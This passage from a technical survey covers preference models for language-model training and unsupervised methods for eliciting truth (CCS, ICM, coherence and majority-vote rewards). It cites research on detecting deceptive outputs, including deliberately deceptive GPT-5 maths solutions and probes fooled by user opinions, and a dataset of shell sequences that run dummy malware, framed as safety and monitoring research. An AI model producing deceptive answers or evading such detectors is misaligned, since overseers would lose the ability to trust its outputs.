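Swapping the responses reverses the sign, which is what "skew-symmetric" means. If every response has the same second number $c$, the formula becomes $c(a_i-a_j)$, so Bradley-Terry is a special case.

The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three vectors of length 0.895, pointing 120 degrees apart, give each answer log-odds of 0.69 over the next, which matches the 67% in the three-rater example. Vectors with more dimensions can represent any set of pairwise preferences. The loss is still a sum over pairs, so removing the transitivity constraint requires no population-level term.

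On four datasets built to contain cycles, the general preference model predicted every verdict correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can get more than two of the three verdicts in a cycle right, so most of the Bradley-Terry models were close to the 67% maximum. On RewardBench, the general model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The general model's figures are its best results among several vector lengths. RewardBench also scores each pair separately, so the gains don't show that the model had learned real cycles. The extra numbers in its vectors may just have made it a better classifier.

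Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of the general model. Suppose a fourth answer beats all three members of a cycle. With two numbers per response, an answer beats only those whose vectors lie within a half-turn on one side of its own. The members of a cycle surround the origin, so no half-turn contains them all. Longer vectors help, but for any fixed length some cycle leaves no room for such a winner. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two kinds of score together:

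$$s(i\succ j)=\underbrace{r_i-r_j}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{v_i^\top W v_j}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. A good enough answer can then win through a high $r$, whatever the cyclic part contains. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
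| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General, 2 numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General, 4 numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Split, 2 numbers and a score | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Split, 4 numbers and a score | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The general model loses its large advantage here, and on Llama plain Bradley-Terry is marginally ahead of it. The split model leads by only about one point, which is a small margin, since removing one of the split model's design features, the fixed length of the vectors, raised the last figure in the table to 71.3%. The two parts also didn't separate cleanly in practice. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they didn't, and Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

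The gains were larger when the preference models were used to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the win rate was 40.9% with a Bradley-Terry model, 42.1% with the general model and 46.8% with the split model. The split-model run also changed the weights of the model's two parts over three rounds. Assuming the rounds are numbered from one, the weights were 2, 1.7 and 1.6 for the transitive part and 0, 0.3 and 0.4 for the cyclic part. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of general instructions, the split model scored 1.75 points higher with this schedule than with equal weights, so some of the improvement came from giving the cyclic part less weight.

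### Nash learning

Once preferences can form a cycle, there may be no best answer to train towards. If the model always gives A, two thirds of raters would prefer C. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies and look for one that no other policy beats:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

In the three-rater example, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, A has an average win rate of 50%, because it ties with itself, beats B 67% of the time and loses to C 67% of the time. The same holds for B and C. Since each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, the objective is still per-example under the separability test.

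Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash mixture is also more stable than a policy trained to maximize a reward model's score. Suppose 34% of raters rank three answers A-B-C, 33% rank them B-C-A, and 33% rank them C-A-B. The reward model gives A the highest score, so without a KL penalty the policy always gives A. If one percentage point of raters moves from A-B-C to B-C-A, the policy switches entirely to B. In the Nash solution, the probabilities of A, B and C change only from about 34%, 32% and 34% to 34%, 34% and 32%. A moderate KL penalty also prevents the sudden switch, because the scores are nearly equal. At $\beta=0.1$, with a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, A is only about 1.3 times as likely as the lowest-scoring answer.

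The mixture doesn't please raters more on average. Always giving A means that one rater gets her first choice, another her second and the third her last, while the mixture gives each rater all three equally often. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) also proves that, without a KL penalty, the Nash solution is a mixture only if no response beats every other by a majority. If one response wins each comparison with 51%, the solution is to give that response every time, so Nash learning protects minorities only when no response wins every comparison.

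To approximate the solution, Munos and colleagues have the model and an opponent each write a response. A preference model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the model's response to the opponent's, and this estimate is the reward. The opponent that worked best was a blend of the current model and the initial one. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the best version won 59.8% of comparisons with a model from ordinary reward training. A version that played only against itself won 48.9%. They say the experiment wasn't designed to show that either their method or ordinary reward training is better, since the two relied on different learned models of preference and they did not tune the settings closely.

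### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, when at least three raters' rankings are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every ranking some chance. With three raters, three responses and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. But a long list of responses will contain many that are nearly equivalent, and a cycle among those does little harm. Real raters also agree about most bad answers. Many datasets have only two responses for each prompt, so they can't contain a cycle.

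There is little evidence about cyclic preferences among human raters. Papers that argue for general preference models tend to cite psychological experiments from 1969 or construct cycles from ratings on separate qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They don't measure how often cycles occur when people compare a language model's responses.

Researchers have measured non-transitive preferences in language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses from three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three systems were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

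Random errors could produce rates like these. If a judge has a true ranking but gets each comparison right only with probability $q$, the chance of a cycle among three responses is

$$q^2(1-q)+(1-q)^2q=q(1-q)$$

A judge that chooses at random produces cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. Independent errors on 4% to 9% of comparisons would explain GPT-4-Turbo's figures. One systematic source of error is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of whether it comes first or second. Xu and colleagues found that it contributed a lot to the cycles but didn't account for all of them. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that changing the instructions helps little, and instead filters inconsistent verdicts out of the data used to train judges.

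In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models chose between pairs of tasks and then had to carry out the one they chose. Models with greater general capability chose more consistently, with fewer cycles.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the rest isn't noise. They had seven open models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four domains, using several wordings and both orders of presentation. Two domains were matters of judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice) and two had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). In nearly every case, the results were incompatible with any single ranking plus random noise, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

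Their test can also fail a model whose preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it were following a single noisy ranking, it would pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 65% fails the test, although the order is still A, B, C. But some failures were real cycles. In the car dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

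Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings, like the three raters in the example. A mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. The rankings may not represent different values, though. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, appeared to use nearly five rankings for city populations, which presumably reflects confusion about facts. In simulations, the method was reliable only up to four rankings. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking.

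### What a single score gains

If most cycles are errors, a model that can't represent them has an advantage, because it averages the errors out instead of learning them. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit from averaging when they ranked 20 systems. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on individual prompts, but there were none after averaging over all prompts. Ranking the systems by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to comparisons between every pair, rather than by comparisons with a single fixed opponent, raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

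Fitting a single score per response also takes less data. With ten responses, a model with no constraints has to learn a separate probability for each of the 45 pairs, but under Bradley-Terry, nine score differences determine them all. Raters can skip most pairs as long as the ones they compare link all the responses. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data the fit needs depends on this connectivity and on how decisively the better response tends to win. In practice, a neural network shares what it learns between responses, so the difference is smaller than these counts suggest, but a general preference model still has more to learn from the same comparisons.

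A developer can test whether the constraint does harm by having people compare all three pairs among three responses, several times and in both orders. Cycles that persist across repetitions and both orders aren't simple noise or position bias, but pairwise comparisons won't show what causes them. The 67% rates in the example could come from three groups with different rankings, or from identical raters who each follow the same circular preference two times in three. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. The cause affects the remedy, because separate groups could each have their own reward model, whereas a circular preference shared by everyone would require a model that can represent cycles.

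## Using agreement between answers in place of labels

The best-known consistency methods use a trusted answer to one prompt as the target for another. When nobody knows which answer to trust, a developer can still require a model's answers to be consistent with each other, and hope that the most consistent set is also correct. This is most appealing for tasks that people can't judge reliably, where human labels may be little better than guesses. However, false answers can also be consistent with each other.

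### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, to recover what a language model represents as true even when it writes something false. CCS leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, in four steps:

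1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each statement.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.
4. Train the probe to give each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", that lowers the loss

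$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the confidence term on the right penalises uncertain outputs. A probe that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, and one that outputs (0.95, 0.05) has a loss of 0.0025. The confidence term alone would be zero if the probe gave both statements a probability of 0, but the consistency term would then add 1.

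This term is relational because it can't be computed from one statement alone. The subtraction in step 3 also makes each statement's result depend on the rest of the dataset. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and another is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the average is (1, 0) for the "Yes" statements and (−1, 0) for the "No" statements, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" but keeps the difference between true and false. If every question has the answer "yes", the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the subtraction removes both differences.

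Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Across the five models that had not already been trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for asking the models directly, 67.2% for asking directly with a correction that made half the predictions positive, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which is encouraging, though it is evidence from one model.

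The loss can't distinguish true from false, because (0.05, 0.95) scores the same as (0.95, 0.05). Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and reported the better one, so the test labels supplied one bit of supervision. They also describe a way to choose the reading that, in principle, needs no labels.

### Features that pass for truth

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. But suppose each prompt also mentions what the user believes. The table gives $(p^+, p^-)$ for a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks agreement with the user.

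| Question | User believes | Truth probe | Agreement probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | yes | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | no | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) |

Both probes have a loss of 0.0025 on every question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the minimum loss with any feature. Let $h(q)$ be an arbitrary assignment of 0 or 1 to each question, and set $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$. The consistency term is then zero, and so is the confidence term, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. With 20 questions there are over a million such assignments, and all of them are optimal.

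They also proved a version for probes that aren't certain of their answers. For any question, $p$ can be replaced with $1-p$ for both statements, which turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8), for example. If the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike, this doesn't change the loss. So for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them all, although a linear probe can usually fit any set of answers when there are fewer training pairs than activation dimensions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which features CCS finds. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained 50 probes from different starting points on a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at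 classifying the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, again chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude to companies, and nearly half the probes still learned her answers for texts about companies.

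The test with explicit opinions is somewhat harsh. Its prompt adds that Alice is an expert whose answers everyone copies, and it ends with "I think it is", so copying Alice is a sensible way to continue the text. But a developer who wants to detect false outputs needs a probe that distinguishes what is true from what fits the prompt, and CCS did not find one in this test.

### What the confidence term does

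Farquhar and colleagues noticed that CCS made nearly the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. Their probes trained on Amazon reviews reached 94% accuracy with only the confidence term, 93% with the full loss, and 67% with only the consistency term. The confidence term must also do more than rule out the solution that gives 0.5 to everything, because ruling out that solution in other ways did not make up for removing the term.

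It pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Consistency alone is easy to achieve along a direction where nothing varies, since every statement then gets a probability near 0.5. What matters is whether the two activations in a pair cancel out relative to how much they vary. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the normalised activations, one of Schouten and Bloem's two formulations amounts to finding the direction $n$ of length 1 that solves

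$$\min_{n}\;\sum_i (n\cdot x_i^+)(n\cdot x_i^-)$$

If a pair's values are 2 and −2 along one direction and 0.1 and −0.1 along another, they are equally consistent along both, but the products are −4 and −0.01. The best direction is an eigenvector of a matrix, so a computer can find it exactly, without a random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starting points, while this method gave 82%. The other formulation divides by the variance along each direction, which removes the preference for large values, and its results were mostly similar. Even then, a direction that represents a perfectly consistent opinion would score the same as one that represents a perfectly consistent truth.

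The calculation also gives each direction an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the pairs oppose each other along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the dataset probably isolates a single feature. On COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two stood out. The top direction predicted the correct choice only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction tracked whether an event was pleasant. The second direction was right 70% of the time. A developer can therefore use the eigenvalues to detect that a dataset has several prominent features, but still has to work out which one is truth.

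### Internal Coherence Maximization

CCS checks only whether two opposite statements get opposite verdicts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask more of the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, looks for a whole set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score to maximise is

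$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute each term, the model reads the other labelled examples in its prompt and assigns a probability to the remaining label. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

Suppose the examples are the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each claim. If the claims favoring honesty and correct code are labeled true, the labels are easy to predict from one another because they follow one concept that the model has learned. Labeling the claims that favor honesty and cheating as true is equally free of contradictions, but those labels are harder to predict. Mutual predictability also helps determine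 which label means "true", which CCS leaves open, because the model has already learned what the word means. Giving every example the same label is a degenerate solution for mutual predictability, which the count of contradictions is meant to rule out.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
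3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and declines.

A change that lowers the score by 5 is accepted 61% of the time at first and 2% of the time after a thousand steps, so the search can escape from a poor set of labels early on. The separate repair step is necessary because $\alpha$ starts at 50. At that value, a contradiction counted in both orders lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.04 in the total log-probability, so a search guided by the score alone would accept many contradictions.

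The search score is a population-level objective, since no label has a score of its own. The ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the labels after the search is per-example. The table compares the test accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on different labels with that of a CCS probe. The reference labels come from the benchmark, except those for preferred responses, which come from one human rater per example.

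| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that a model would have learned poorly from human labels. Accuracy on the true-answer task fell only moderately when all eight starting labels were wrong. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the Llama models had seen the benchmarks during pretraining, but the models did little better than chance before they saw any labelled examples.

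ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the prompt didn't reveal this. ICM did no better than guessing.

#### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. Production examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so they split 5,000 pairs of responses into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. Within each set of linked claims, the label with the highest confidence determined the others. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and then ran reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes.

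On average, the assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The judge was another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison doesn't show that people would rate the two equally.

With 5,000 pairs each, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets it was right 66% of the time, while most of the other reward models were near chance. But ICM beat human supervision by 6% on Sonnet and 15.2% on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku when people had labelled only 512 pairs. ICM is therefore most useful when human labels are scarce or poor, and less useful when experts can provide thousands of good ones.

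### Coherent labels against equally accurate ones

ICM labels contain mistakes, yet models trained on them do about as well as models trained on correct labels. To test whether this is simply because models tolerate noise, Wen and colleagues corrupted labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Llama models given the corrupted labels in their prompts did substantially worse on every task than with ICM's labels.

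*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) repeated the comparison on a task where the model had to predict the views of different populations, such as the most common answer to a survey question in a given country. ICM inferred the group's answers to other questions, and these became examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on questions from 13 countries was 63.9% without examples, 71.7% with ICM's examples and about 71% with the real survey answers as examples. On questions about the views of American political groups, the corresponding accuracies were 69.5%, 81.9% and 81.0%.

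Examples with labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the effect on the country data is unclear. Mahbub and colleagues write that the gap was about eight points and that the less coherent labels did no better than using no examples, but their detailed results show 67.0% for those labels, 4.7 points below ICM and three points above no examples.

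Both experiments equalise how many labels are wrong but not which ones. ICM's errors probably fall on questions that are hard to judge, such as one on which a country is almost evenly split. Random corruption also produces obvious errors, such as a label claiming that most Brazilians oppose equal rights for women, and a few of these could mislead a model about the whole task. The experiments show that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a set of labels, but a fairer test of coherence would match both the number of errors and how obvious they are.

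ICM also depends on what the model learned about a group in pretraining. It did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria or Russia, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil. With a small model, OLMo 3 7B, it made results worse on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues then added four real survey answers for each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, choosing the questions where the labels were least predictable. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four real answers were chosen at random. This suggests that the search can settle on very different accounts of Nigerian opinion, and that a few real answers can determine which. As in Ramesh and colleagues' survey experiment, the target is each group's most common answer, so minority opinions within a group don't count.

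### Coherence as regularisation

If nobody supplies labels, it isn't obvious where the improvement comes from. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model:

$$\chi=\sum_n\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

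The negative of this number is the description length, roughly the number of bits needed to record the answers using the model's predictions. Answers that follow a simple pattern need fewer bits.

One of the paper's examples is about the sauces people put on burgers and fries. Suppose 30% use mayonnaise on both, and four other combinations, such as mustard with ketchup, have 17.5% each. Then 35% of people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, so each is more popular than mayonnaise for that food. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, and takes 1.7 bits to encode compared with 2.5 for each of the others. Maximising coherence can therefore select different answers from those that look best for each question separately.

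Preferring short descriptions is a form of regularisation, which discourages a learner from fitting its training data with an overcomplicated rule. If $N$ randomly chosen questions have labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy on those labels differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 32 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, and 17 points for one that takes 25 bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that measuring description length with the best available approximation to the source of the true answers gives the highest lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. A pretrained model is the natural candidate for that approximation. They point out that the method with the best lower bound isn't necessarily the best in practice, and they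 did not compare it with other kinds of regularisation.

The theorem covers learning from some labels with help from coherence, but ICM uses no labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone can be enough because the pretrained model already reflects its training data, but they give only a heuristic argument.

ICM's score also differs from $\chi$ in that it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, so it ignores how likely the set was to begin with. If 1% of people hold two unusual beliefs that always go together, each belief predicts the other perfectly, and the pair gets the highest possible mutual predictability, but its coherence under the formula above is poor, at −6.6 bits. A conspiracy theory whose parts all imply one another would have the same advantage under ICM's score.

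#### Evidence for and against

Qiu and colleagues claim that judging answers together can expose deception that can't be seen in any single answer. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to mathematics problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so the result may not carry over to a model that deceives without being asked.

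They also suggest that being plausible across many related questions at once is equivalent to being truthful. That is too strong, because a consistent falsehood is plausible across questions too. Another of their experiments shows how coherence can favour something other than truth. They repeatedly resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time showing it the other answers. The scientific answers drifted into the emotional style, until photosynthesis was described as a "sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly.

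On school mathematics, the same kind of resampling raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but picking the best round requires labels. Early versions sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. To reduce this, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers from the model's original distribution.

### Rewarding the majority answer

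Reinforcement learning can use agreement in a simpler way. The model answers a question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. The reward depends only on attempts at the same prompt, so the objective is still per-example.

A majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the correct one 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is correct 73% of the time. Training then makes the majority answer more common, so the next vote is more decisive. If the model picks the correct answer only 40% of the time, the same process trains it towards the wrong one.

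We should therefore expect early gains. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct one 20% of the time. Accuracy starts at 44%. If training moves the model toward its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there. By then the model gives the same answer to each question every time, including the 40 it gets wrong.

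Yuxin Zuo and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on majority votes more than doubled an open Qwen model's score on a set of competition problems. Wen and colleagues point to evidence that even random rewards raise Qwen models' benchmark scores, and attribute this to test problems leaking into the training data. A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that majority votes helped, unless it is compared with a run on random rewards.

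Because all questions share the same parameters, training can also leave the model much less accurate than when it started, for example by teaching it to answer "0" to every problem. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that training on majority votes at first improved performance about as much as training on correct answers, but performance eventually collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when Yu and colleagues used their agreement reward for calibration alone. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model can't recover, because its answers all get the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. The reward stays at its maximum, so a developer without labels would see no sign of the collapse.

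### Three harder tests

Most benchmarks for these methods have three convenient properties that real tasks may lack: truth is the most prominent feature, the examples divide evenly between true and false, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

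They tested CCS and principal component analysis on the activations of Llama models. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples and then relabels them with its own earlier labels in the prompt. They used this in place of ICM, which takes much more compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. The last method was easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe is trained on labels for a simple task (here, whether one number is larger than another) and then applied to the hard task.

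**Prominent features other than truth.** The model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When the prompt attributed one of them, chosen at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent to the model.

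The same thing happened with features that nobody had inserted. When the question in the prompt was whether a politician's statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the question was whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' predictions matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its explicitness. The question often did not determine which feature a method found.

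Subtracting averages should remove information about truth when every training example has the same label. CCS and principal component analysis did get much worse when trained only on correct mathematics solutions. But when trained only on incorrect ones, they unexpectedly did as well as with balanced data or better, so this explanation of what the subtraction removes is incomplete.

A more practical test used sequences of ten shell commands (text instructions to a computer). Some sequences did ordinary work, and others downloaded and ran dummy malware. Attacks would normally be very rare, so Canavan and colleagues used training data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on this data, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model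 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

The dataset also contains an accidental clue to which sequences are safe. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could score higher by recognising the weaker model's style, so it might do worse on real attacks.

Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that are matters of value, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the claims. They measured how much of the total variance in scores came from within the mathematics examples. This share is 100% if every political claim gets the same middling score, and 50% if the two kinds of example have identical scores. It was below 60% for every method that lacked labels for the task, even though some of these methods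 separated correct from incorrect solutions well. If both kinds of example have the same average score, a share of 60% means that the scores for political claims are spread about 82% as widely as those for mathematics, so a user would see almost as much confidence about the political claims as about the mathematics.

These failures occurred even though the unsupervised probes had some help from labels. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified problems, and they used the test labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true". They did not test fine-tuning or ICM itself, so those might do better.

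#### Partial remedies

Clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately should make a distracting cue less prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed this for CCS, but Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

They also combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track truth. One version gave each probe a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the ensemble so far. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task. A third approach trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Ensembles built from principal components were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the politicians' statements. Each remedy helped in some tests, but none was reliable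 across all three problems. If most probes track the professor's opinion, an ensemble weighted by agreement will too. The easy labels can correct this, but only if the model represents truth the same way on the easy and hard tasks.

Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may go undetected, because developers use these methods when they have no labels to test them with. Even without labels, a developer can test whether a professor's opinion affects a method's verdicts by inserting the opinion at random and counting how often the verdict matches it. If the opinion has no effect, the verdict will match it half the time, whichever solutions are correct. This test covers only the cues that someone thinks to insert.
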